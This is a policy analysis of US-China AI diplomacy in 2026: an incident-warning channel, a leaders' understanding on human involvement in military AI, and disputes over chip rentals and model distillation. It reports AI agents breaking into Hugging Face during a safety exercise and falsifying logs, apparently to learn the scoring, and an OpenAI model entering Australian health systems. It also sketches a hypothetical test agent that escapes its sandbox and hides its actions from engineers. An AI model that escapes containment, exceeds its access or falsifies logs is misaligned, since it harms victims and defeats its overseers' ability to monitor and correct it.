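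The texts differ in substance only on the last point. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. The Foreign Ministry answered that China "attaches importance" to the American position and that all parties could keep discussing the question. That is a polite way of declining, though Mint notes that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account. Fakti.bg's *US, China set up AI incident hotline* reports that the State Department told American diplomats to use "superintelligence" in official documents.

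The difference could matter in an emergency. A Chinese official who receives a warning of a "super intelligence incident" might think that a machine smarter than humans has escaped, when the Americans mean that an ordinary AI agent has stolen a password. The two governments could avoid this confusion by listing the kinds of event they want reported, even if they kept using different terms for the technology.

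They also disagree about what the talks might lead to. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On 28 September a foreign reporter asked the Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun whether China was moving towards the narrower American approach, which focuses on safety and warnings. Sputnik's Chinese-language report says Guo only restated China's preference for the United Nations and its willingness to talk to Washington. A warning line fits both positions because it creates no rules for anyone else.

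### Whether the dialogue has met

China's Commerce Ministry counts the New York trade talks of 20 September as the dialogue's first session, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Greer joined He Lifeng and Bessent there, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. But Yeni Şafak describes the November talks as the first. The Chinese version fits the official texts better, since both governments wrote of a "next" exchange.

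It is unclear whether that next exchange took place and, if it did, who attended and what followed. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a date as of 17 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week, but their meeting could not replace a session of officials able to settle how the two governments send each other warnings.

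Bessent gave the best account of American intentions in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. He said the two countries were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to compare testing methods, but EconoTimes points out that China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention this, so it was an American expectation rather than an agreed agenda item.

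Exchanges about testing could reduce the need for warnings. At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan suggested that experts from both countries discuss how to build sandboxes (closed environments for testing AI models) that models cannot escape. They could also discuss how to test a model that behaves differently once it recognises a test, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

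### What nobody has defined

Neither government has said publicly which events call for a warning. Stan reports that when Bessent proposed the channel in New York, he wanted alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security. The September announcements dropped the national security condition. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether an incident means a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash.

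Analysts disagree about the threshold for reporting an incident. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge expects that the two countries would have to warn each other whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chan thinks they would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold could overwhelm both governments with notices about trivial break-ins. Chan's has a worse flaw, because a government may misread an intrusion long before it does any damage. The two sides could reach a workable compromise by reporting any unauthorised entry into a sensitive network, such as a power grid, a hospital or a government system, whether or not it causes harm.

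It would make more sense to give the duty to report an incident to the government of the country where the company or person running the AI agent is based. Bessent spoke of a government reporting incidents that involve "its" models, according to EconoTimes, but a criminal in a third country can download a Chinese model and attack an American bank with it without Beijing knowing.

Nobody has said who would answer reports, either. The trade officials who lead the dialogue are unlikely to monitor network intrusions around the clock. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps from the existing AI safety institutions. Offices that already handle network emergencies day and night, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its Chinese counterpart, CNCERT, could also do the job. Their staff can read an intrusion log, but they would need a quick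 way to reach decision-makers. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

The public statements set no deadline, so "promptly" could mean an hour or a week. They also do not specify whether that time is counted from when a company notices a problem or from when its government hears of it, or what the recipient of a warning should do next. Neither government is likely to rule out retaliation, but each could agree to acknowledge a warning and put its technical staff in touch with the other's before acting on a suspicion.

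### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done, VOA reports. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that they seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the exercise was scored.

The dates matter most for an incident channel. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and press coverage of it, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. So for a week after the attack ended, OpenAI could not have warned anyone that the attackers were its agents, and neither could the US government if it was relying on OpenAI.

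The other case involved a foreign government. During internal training and testing in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia later announced the breach, but neither EconoTimes nor VOA reports how long OpenAI took to tell the Australian government.

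Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect that Washington was attacking its health statistics. China would be much less willing to accept an American company's word that its model had entered a government system by mistake.

### An American agent in a Chinese power company

Suppose an American AI company is testing an agent on a Friday in summer. The company has told the agent to break into a practice network, a common test of hacking ability. At 9 p.m. in California, which is midnight in Washington and noon on Saturday in Beijing, the agent gets out of its sandbox. It finds a stolen maintenance password online and uses it to enter the office network of a power company in southern China.

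By 2 p.m. Beijing time, the power company's security staff have noticed connections from a rented server in the United States, hundreds of machines probed within minutes, and gaps where someone has deleted records. They disconnect what they can and call the authorities. By 4 p.m. the case has reached the Ministry of State Security.

An escaped test agent would leave these traces, but so would an American operation preparing to cut off the electricity in a war. The server's location proves little, because hackers from many countries rent servers in the United States. The speed suggests AI, which makes an American source more likely but does not show whether anyone gave an order.

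Chinese officials would probably suspect an attack first. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had warned in September of AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure and named two American models as signs of what was possible. Officials who expect the United States to misuse AI will interpret an ambiguous intrusion as misuse. They also risk more by mistaking an attack for an accident, which could leave a city without power, than by mistaking an accident for an attack, which would lead them to make a false accusation. Scholars at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warn that AI-enabled cyber incidents could easily be "misinterpreted as intentional escalation".

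At 6 p.m. in Beijing (6 a.m. in Washington), a Chinese official asks through the channel whether the United States is responsible. The American on duty knows nothing about the incident. It is 3 a.m. in California, the company's engineers are asleep, and the agent has hidden its actions from them too. Even if an engineer has noticed, the company's lawyers may want to know more before anyone calls the government.

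"We have no knowledge of this" would then be an honest answer, but a guilty government would give the same one. The duty officer could not be sure the answer was true for the whole US government, because few people know about each covert operation. He would have to ask the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, and either might refuse to tell him.

The company finds the problem at midnight Beijing time, stops the agent and calls Washington. That is 12 hours after the intrusion began, which is much faster than OpenAI managed in July. In those 12 hours, Chinese leaders could have accused the United States publicly, broken into an American network in return or raised the alert level of their own cyber forces. They would be more tempted to do all three if the two countries were already in a crisis over Taiwan.

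### What would make a warning believable

A bare denial is nearly useless, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 10 percent chance that the intrusion is an accident and a 90 percent chance that it is an American attack. If a guilty government is as likely to deny responsibility as an innocent one, a denial leaves the chance of an accident at 10 percent. If Washington also sends details that an innocent government would be 20 times as likely to send as a guilty one, the odds of an accident rise from 1:9 to 20:9, or about 69 percent. Beijing would still have plenty of doubt, but it would have a reason to wait and check.

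The most useful details are therefore those that Chinese investigators can confirm for themselves and that an attacker would want to keep secret.

| What Washington would send | How Beijing could check it |
|---|---|
| When the intrusion began, and from which servers | Compare it with the power company's own records |
| Every machine the agent entered, including any the company has missed | Look for traces on those machines |
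| Which company ran the agent, and what task it had set | See whether the agent's actions fit the task |
| When the company stopped the agent, and how to block any remaining copies | Watch whether the activity ends |
| What the Americans do not yet know | Not at once, but later corrections will look less like a changing story |

The list of machines would be the strongest evidence, because a spy agency would not normally reveal a hiding place that the victim had not found. But an agency with ten hiding places might give up three to protect the rest, so Beijing could not treat even this as proof. By sharing the details, the Americans would also reveal how capable an unreleased model was and perhaps which software flaw it had used, and the company might object to telling a competitor's government. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect such sensitive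 information.

Beijing would also have a strong reason to believe Washington if the message arrived before the power company had noticed anything, because an attacker has no interest in exposing an undiscovered operation. A short early message that says what is still unknown would therefore be more useful than a complete one two days later. But the channel can only be as fast as the slowest company to report an incident. Triolo thinks both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. The Super Intelligence Force is already reviewing how American agencies learn of such incidents.

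### A Chinese agent in an American water company

Washington would be just as suspicious if the roles were reversed. If a Chinese company's test agent entered the network of an American water utility, American officials would think first of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that they link to the Chinese state. General Timothy Haugh, then the head of Cyber Command, said that Volt Typhoon and similar groups had sought ways to disrupt foreign military intervention in a conflict involving China, according to China-US Focus. A water utility that serves a naval base would be a likely target for that purpose.

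Beijing routinely denies carrying out such operations, and Washington does not believe the denials. A message blaming a private company's runaway agent would look like another denial unless it came with details like those in the table. The Chinese government could probably get those details from the company quickly, since it has more power over technology firms than the US government does. But the company's managers might hide the failure from regulators for fear of punishment, and officials might hesitate to admit to the Americans that a Chinese company had lost control of its agent.

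An American president would also have less time to check quietly. If a water utility or a member of Congress announced a Chinese attack on drinking water, he would be under pressure to respond that day. A warning from China would help him far more if it arrived before the news broke than if it looked like a reply to the news.

### Lines that worked and calls that went unanswered

Journalists have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which actually carried text by teleprinter rather than voice. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up that link in June 1963, after messages between the capitals had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Each government promised to keep its end running and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The announcements of September 2026, unlike the 1963 agreement, do not specify who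 would receive a message.

Its use in June 1967 closely resembles the case of the power company. During the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft from a carrier in the Mediterranean to investigate. Soviet commanders could have mistaken the aircraft for an American intervention in the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Premier Alexei Kosygin which ship had been attacked, which carrier had sent the aircraft, and that they were only going to investigate. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow had some way to check what he said.

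But the United States and China have a worse record. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the continental United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China refused. Its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two militaries had good reason to talk, but Beijing chose to show its anger by refusing the call.

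Biden and Xi agreed that November to restore military contacts, but progress was slow. The following June, the researcher Christian Ruhl proposed a separate line for AI in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024). Later that month he explained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) why the existing US-China crisis hotline does not work. CBS News reports that the two governments also agreed at the September summit to speed up their work on military crisis communications. That work would be useful if an AI intrusion led either army to raise its alert level.

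An AI channel that carries written warnings could avoid part of the problem of 2023, when Wei could punish Washington by refusing to take Austin's call. Chinese technicians could read a warning, search the machines it lists and brief their leaders even while the Foreign Ministry publicly refused to speak to the Americans. This would work only if Beijing kept technicians on duty during a quarrel and let them open messages without first asking permission.

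### Whether the channel is only symbolic

A sceptic could reasonably say that the governments have announced a line with no number, operator or rules. Both leaders gained a result for their summit while giving up almost nothing. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the current relationship allows. If he is right, the hard questions may stay unanswered.

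Another argument for the channel is that neither leader has to change his AI policy to use it. The main drawback is embarrassment, because each government would have to tell a rival about its own companies' failures. Governments often prefer to hide such failures, so the first voluntary warning would be better evidence of commitment than official statements.

Either side could abuse the channel by passing off deliberate intrusions as accidents, and a few such cases would make later warnings worthless. Leaders might also rely on a line that nobody had tested. Regular practice messages would reduce that risk, and an unanswered one would quickly show that nobody was monitoring the other end.

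Chan suggests starting modestly with "selective sharing", in which the two sides would discuss incidents of concern using limited and partly public information, and build from there. The Hugging Face case would suit this, because OpenAI and METR have already published reports on it. American and Chinese officials could work through the case as if the victim had been a Chinese company, and establish when Washington could have sent a warning, to which office, and with what evidence. By OpenAI's dates, the earliest it could have sent one was 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

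## The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, eight weeks after they agreed on the incident channel. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed on a rule about how their armed forces use AI. It is the only one of the two leaders' 2026 AI agreements that would restrict what either government may do.

### What each side reported

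Bessent said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

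The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the article does not mention military decisions. Xi had used almost the same words in Shanghai in July and in Washington in September, so they are not evidence that he agreed to anything new. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding.

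Trump spoke about regulation rather than weapons. On the day of the meeting, he told NBC that he and Xi thought some guardrails were a good thing. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presented this remark as an agreement. HuffPost Greece, crediting Reuters, quotes him in Greek translation as saying that guardrails are good "at least on a minimum basis". Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. "Minimum guardrails" is therefore Trump's loose description of a conversation, and he did not connect it with the armed forces. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he promised "joint guardrails" at the White House the next day because the technology "may be too super", but gave no details.

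The understanding may have come from the leaders' conversation rather than the preparations for it. Days before the summit, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) listed the planned AI topics as incident warnings, testing methods and misuse. UDN's list of about 15 officials at the meeting, which may be incomplete, includes Bessent and He Lifeng but no defence official from either country.

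Bessent was in the room, so he is probably right that the leaders agreed on the general idea. His wording is less reliable evidence of exactly what they agreed, because he gave three versions in one interview and had a reason to make a trip with few concrete results sound productive.

### The nuclear statement of 2024

Biden and Xi made a narrower promise in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary included the same point.

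| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Key words | "Human control" | Humans "involved"; AI not "autonomous" |
| Scope | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions", or only "major" ones |
| Form | White House statement, echoed in the Chinese summary | Bessent's interview; the Chinese account has only the general call for human control |
| Clearest breach | A machine decides to launch | A machine starts a large attack that nobody ordered |

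The older nuclear promise is clearer because it covers a single decision that very few people in either country can make. "Control" is also a stricter standard than "involved", since a person can take part in a decision without controlling it. Robert Daly of the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, said the principle might sound obvious but was the first nuclear agreement of any kind between the two countries, according to CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*.

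Even so, the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind it, so a president could make the decision himself but base it on an AI system's false warning of incoming missiles.

Bessent's version would include nuclear weapons, because a nuclear strike is a "major" military action. In that sense the Trump administration has affirmed the principle, although Bessent did not cite the earlier statement. Xi did not name nuclear weapons, but his call for human control also covers them.

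The declaration that the leaders issued with President Vladimir Putin of Russia on the day they met was an obvious place to repeat the 2024 wording. It said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The full text does not mention AI. Adding a line about it would have needed Putin's consent, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that he said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

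### "Any", "major", "launched" and "involved"

Bessent's three versions would require different things of an army. If humans must have a part in "any" military decision, the rule covers even a drone's choice of a single truck as a target. If the rule covers only "major military actions", that choice is probably exempt. And if a human must be involved only when an operation is "launched", a general can comply by ordering an attack and leaving every later decision to machines.

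"Major" could refer to the number of lives at risk, the type of weapon or the danger of a wider war. Sinking a patrol boat is a small action by the first two measures, but in the South China Sea it could start a war. The danger of war is the most useful measure for these two governments, though officers cannot know beforehand which clash will escalate. A list of actions would be easier to apply, and it could include attacks of any size on the other country's territory, forces or satellites.

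Bessent's word, "involved", is vaguer still. It could describe a person who approves each attack, one who watches the system and can step in to stop it, or one who only sets its limits beforehand.

It also fits an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must remain in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Quick approval should count only if the officer could realistically have refused, which requires enough time to think and some information that did not come from the machine.

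### Two destroyers near Taiwan

Suppose an American and a Chinese destroyer are sailing near each other off Taiwan, each with a missile-defence system. A missile flying just above the waves at 900 metres a second comes over the horizon 27 kilometres away and arrives 30 seconds later. If six come at once and the ship has to fire at them at least 10 seconds before they hit, an officer has 20 seconds to decide about all of them, or just over three seconds each.

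The American captain switches his system to automatic for as long as the alert lasts, and the Chinese captain has an officer approve each shot by pressing a button. Both governments could say that a human was involved.

The danger of letting a machine shoot down missiles is that it may mistake a crewed aircraft for one. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen. The battery's system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and its human crew accepted the classification. The same mistake near Taiwan could kill a Chinese or American pilot during a crisis.

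Giving an officer three seconds to press a button would do little to prevent this. The two navies would gain more by keeping the automatic mode off until an attack seemed likely and setting it not to fire at anything that might have a crew.

### Two swarms of drones

The two sides could differ more when they attack. Each might send 200 drones to find and destroy missile launchers along a coast, with one army requiring an officer to approve every target over a video link. If the drones found 120 possible targets in 10 minutes, the officer would have five seconds for each. If the enemy jammed the link, the drones could not attack.

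The commander of the other army approves a search area, a type of target and a two-hour limit, and the drones then choose and attack individual targets without his approval. But he may have spent a day drawing the area so that it contains no villages. The first army does not obviously exercise more human judgement, and both armies would satisfy Bessent's wording.

The two armies differ more clearly if the two governments agree to a ceasefire after one hour. The first army's officer stops approving targets. The second army's commander has to recall his drones, and if the enemy is jamming his link, they keep attacking until their time runs out. Two nuclear powers trying to end a fight would care more about whether someone can stop an attack than about whether someone approved each target. A useful rule would therefore require drones to stop attacking when they lose contact. But this would make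 the drones easier to defeat by jamming, so both armies would resist the rule.

### Why both leaders could agree

Neither leader had to accept the other's view of AI risk to reach this understanding. Trump can dismiss the risk of an AI takeover and still want a general, rather than a program, to decide whether to attack, because even a program that works as designed can misread a radar signal. Chen Yixin's list of AI risks included warfare but not loss of control.

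Each side also has reason to fear the other's automation. Liao says the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster so that it can act before its adversaries. Beijing can point to the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September to expand the American military's use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Even a government that fully trusted its own machines would want a promise that the other side's machines would not start a war.

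The promise also suits both men personally. Each has the final say over whether his forces attack and has no reason to give that decision to software. For Xi, a weapon that could start a war on its own would also weaken the Party's control over the army.

The understanding also required much smaller concessions than nuclear disarmament, which Trump wanted to discuss on the same trip. Keeping humans involved in decisions doesn't require either country to give up weapons or reveal how many it has. UDN reports that on the flight home Trump said it was very difficult for anyone to say they had 4,000 nuclear weapons and would give up half. China refuses three-way talks on cutting arsenals because its own is much smaller.

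The understanding also does not slow the AI race. Bessent told CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition", and Washington had tightened its chip rules three days before the summit. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026).

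### Whether the promise is worth anything

Without a written text, either government can later say that it agreed to less than Bessent claimed. The two governments can put agreements in writing when they want to, as in September, when they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News.

Compliance with a signed text would still be nearly impossible to verify. The same missile launcher can run in manual or automatic mode, and a crew can switch between them quickly, so an inspector who saw it in manual mode could not know how it would be set the next day. Records of who approved each shot would help, but they would also reveal how the weapon works, and a government could alter them before handing them over. After a clash, the government could claim that an officer had given the order.

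Both armies also want AI largely because it is fast. If one side's officers take 20 seconds to approve each strike and the other side's drones don't wait for approval, the side that keeps its promise may lose the battle. The pressure to break the promise would be greatest in a war, when keeping it would matter most.

Defenders of the understanding can reply that armies make many of these choices years before a war. A planner who knows the president has promised that humans will make the decisions can order weapons with a manual mode and a reliable way to recall them, and can train enough officers to use both. If nobody plans for this, a wartime commander may have to let the machines decide.

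The promise works only if the planners receive it as an order. Xi heads the Chinese armed forces and could give one directly. Bessent has no authority over the US military, so Trump or Hegseth would have to give the order. Congress could also act. In June Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced two bills on military AI, one meant to preserve human accountability and judgement. Neither has passed, but his party takes control of both chambers in January.

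The critics are probably right about combat between the two countries, where a slow army could lose. Their argument is weaker for peacetime or a crisis, because a government that does not want a war gains nothing from a machine that can start one. The understanding could help before any fighting begins, even if both sides abandoned it afterwards.

The understanding also gives the two governments a sentence to work on in their AI dialogue, although they would first have to agree on its wording in English and Chinese. They could put it in the action plan they promised in Shenzhen to draw up for their relationship, or announce it at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The easiest way to start would be to repeat the nuclear wording of 2024, which Beijing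 has already accepted, and then extend it to cover attacks on each other's forces.

Liao says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he told VOA. The scenario of the two destroyers would be a suitable first exercise. Naval officers from both countries could discuss what they would do if the other country's navy shot down an aircraft and blamed its ship's software. They could do this without disclosing how their own systems are set.

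## Chip controls, copied models and restricted access

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power in other countries. Washington defends such rules as national security, while Beijing calls them containment, an effort to hold back China's development. The two governments also disagree over AI models. American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models, and some developers, including Anthropic, do not offer theirs to users in China. These disputes affect AI safety because each new measure gives one government another reason to distrust the other while their officials are trying to discuss shared dangers.

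### Renting chips abroad

American rules have for several years barred companies based in China from buying the most advanced AI chips, but renting time on such chips elsewhere seemed legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of American AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. Smugglers probably moved some of the chips on to China.

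The new rule on chip rentals requires a licence when a supplier knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

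That cluster is small for a frontier laboratory but still useful. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips that calculate about as fast as the H100. With 750 of them, the same work would take almost three times as long. The rule therefore mainly slows Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, rather than stopping them, and the provider renting out the chips can still apply for a licence to exceed the limit.

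The rule also covers chips already installed. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for American companies that report on what they do there.

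The legal basis is open to challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the bureau had asked Congress for a new law to cover remote access. The bureau now says such rentals have been illegal since 2023. A Chinese company that relied on the old advice could fairly complain that Washington had changed the rules retroactively.

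According to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of a split in the administration, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had argued for looser limits. Bessent, who leads the AI talks, therefore also runs one of the two bodies behind the latest chip restrictions. He Lifeng has to deal with him on both subjects, even if American officials keep them on separate agendas.

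### The H200 and the June suspension

In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, according to Mint's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit ahead of APEC*. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that sales would keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology. Nvidia once held about 95 percent of the Chinese market.

Few customers have come back. Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence and that there had been "a paucity of orders", The Straits Times reports. He said the Chinese were trying to build their own chips and were "probably many years behind". The weak demand does not show that China has enough computing power, because a country that expects its supplier to cut it off has reason to buy domestic chips even when they are worse. China also appears to want better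 chips than the H200. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, alleged in July that Moonshot AI had acquired servers with Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, which the United States restricts, and had used others in Thailand, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

In June, foreign nationals also temporarily lost access to Mythos and Fable 5, two of Anthropic's most capable models. The suspension affected British and Japanese users as well as Chinese ones, but Anthropic already refused to serve customers inside China, so the direct effect was smaller there than in countries that had been relying on American AI. The suspension gave Beijing a useful example of the risk of depending on the United States, and it strengthens the sales pitch for Chinese models that anyone can download and keep.

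### How one model copies another

Distillation trains a weaker model, the student, to imitate a more capable one, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to produce similar answers. The developer never obtains the teacher's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But the student can acquire much of the teacher's skill for a fraction of the cost, because the teacher's developer has already paid for the trial and error. The teacher's written reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student how to reach an answer.

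Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American officials object when a company does it secretly, on a huge scale and against the terms of use.

US officials have repeatedly accused Chinese companies of copying American AI models in 2026. Kratsios made the general charge in an April memorandum. In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. The agencies wrote that copying campaigns formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop.

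Anthropic published its own report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), two days later. It says that the companies reached Anthropic's models through resellers, who opened thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment details. The table gives the report's largest counts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
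| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover different periods, so comparing them directly obscures how intense some campaigns were. DeepSeek averaged more than 860,000 exchanges a day, over three times Moonshot's average if Moonshot was active for the whole three months.

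According to Anthropic, Moonshot sometimes passed requests from users of its Kimi model to Claude and gave them Claude's answers without telling them. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period and says Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. It accuses DeepSeek of a similar practice.

If this is true, Beijing has its own reason to be angry with Moonshot, because its users' sensitive data went to an American company. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer at a large state-owned company revealed working passwords. Chen Yixin had warned about careless citizens who put secrets into foreign AI products, but these users had chosen a Chinese one.

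### How good the evidence is

Anthropic can see which accounts send it requests and what they ask, but not inside a Chinese company's training system, so it has to partly infer how the answers were used. It has not published the records behind its counts, and doing so would expose customers' data and its detection methods. It also has a commercial interest, since Chinese rivals undercut its prices and it is preparing to sell shares to the public.

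Some evidence comes from outside the company. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the American research group Redwood Research, found that the model called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. A model trained on Claude's answers would be expected to do this. But it does not prove that Moonshot collected those answers by fraud, because transcripts of conversations with Claude also circulate on the internet and through data sellers.

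The public accounts also do not fully match. The security agencies say that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic's account of Moonshot mentions mostly Opus, an older and less capable line of models. Elsewhere, Anthropic says that one distillation case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, but it does not name the company. The government may have information that Anthropic left out, but the public cannot yet verify the specific charge about Fable.

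The agencies have a weaker case against the Chinese state than against the companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies say the copying happened "likely with Chinese government awareness" but present no direct evidence that Beijing directed it.

Several Chinese companies therefore probably copied American models on a large scale, but it is much less certain how much of their progress this explains. Kratsios himself wrote in April that the copies only "appear" to match the originals, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

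### Beijing's answer

China's Commerce Ministry replied on 9 September, the day after the agencies' accusation. A spokesperson called the charge baseless and described distillation as a common practice by which models learn from each other, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The spokesperson said that American companies distil Chinese models too, and that Washington was using its security agencies to protect private companies and a monopoly on computing power.

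The ministry has a point about double standards, but Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models, while Anthropic forbids what they are accused of doing. The ministry's better argument is its complaint that American companies write "broad geographical restrictions" into their user agreements. A Chinese laboratory willing to pay full price for Claude and follow every other rule still could not use it. The ban helps explain why the companies went through resellers, but it does not excuse stolen credit cards, which the ministry did not address.

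Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's claims, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request for comment sent outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. In the same statement, it said China was willing to hold the AI dialogue the two presidents had agreed to.

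### Whether a copy loses its safeguards

American officials also present copying as a safety problem. A company like Anthropic trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, and it runs classifiers and account checks on its own servers. A copied model doesn't come with those classifiers and checks, and it learns to refuse only to the extent that refusals appear among the answers the copier collects. A company that asks millions of questions about programming will collect few refusals, but the reasoning skill its model gains carries over to other subjects. The model could become good enough at biology to help with a weapon without having learned to refuse such requests.

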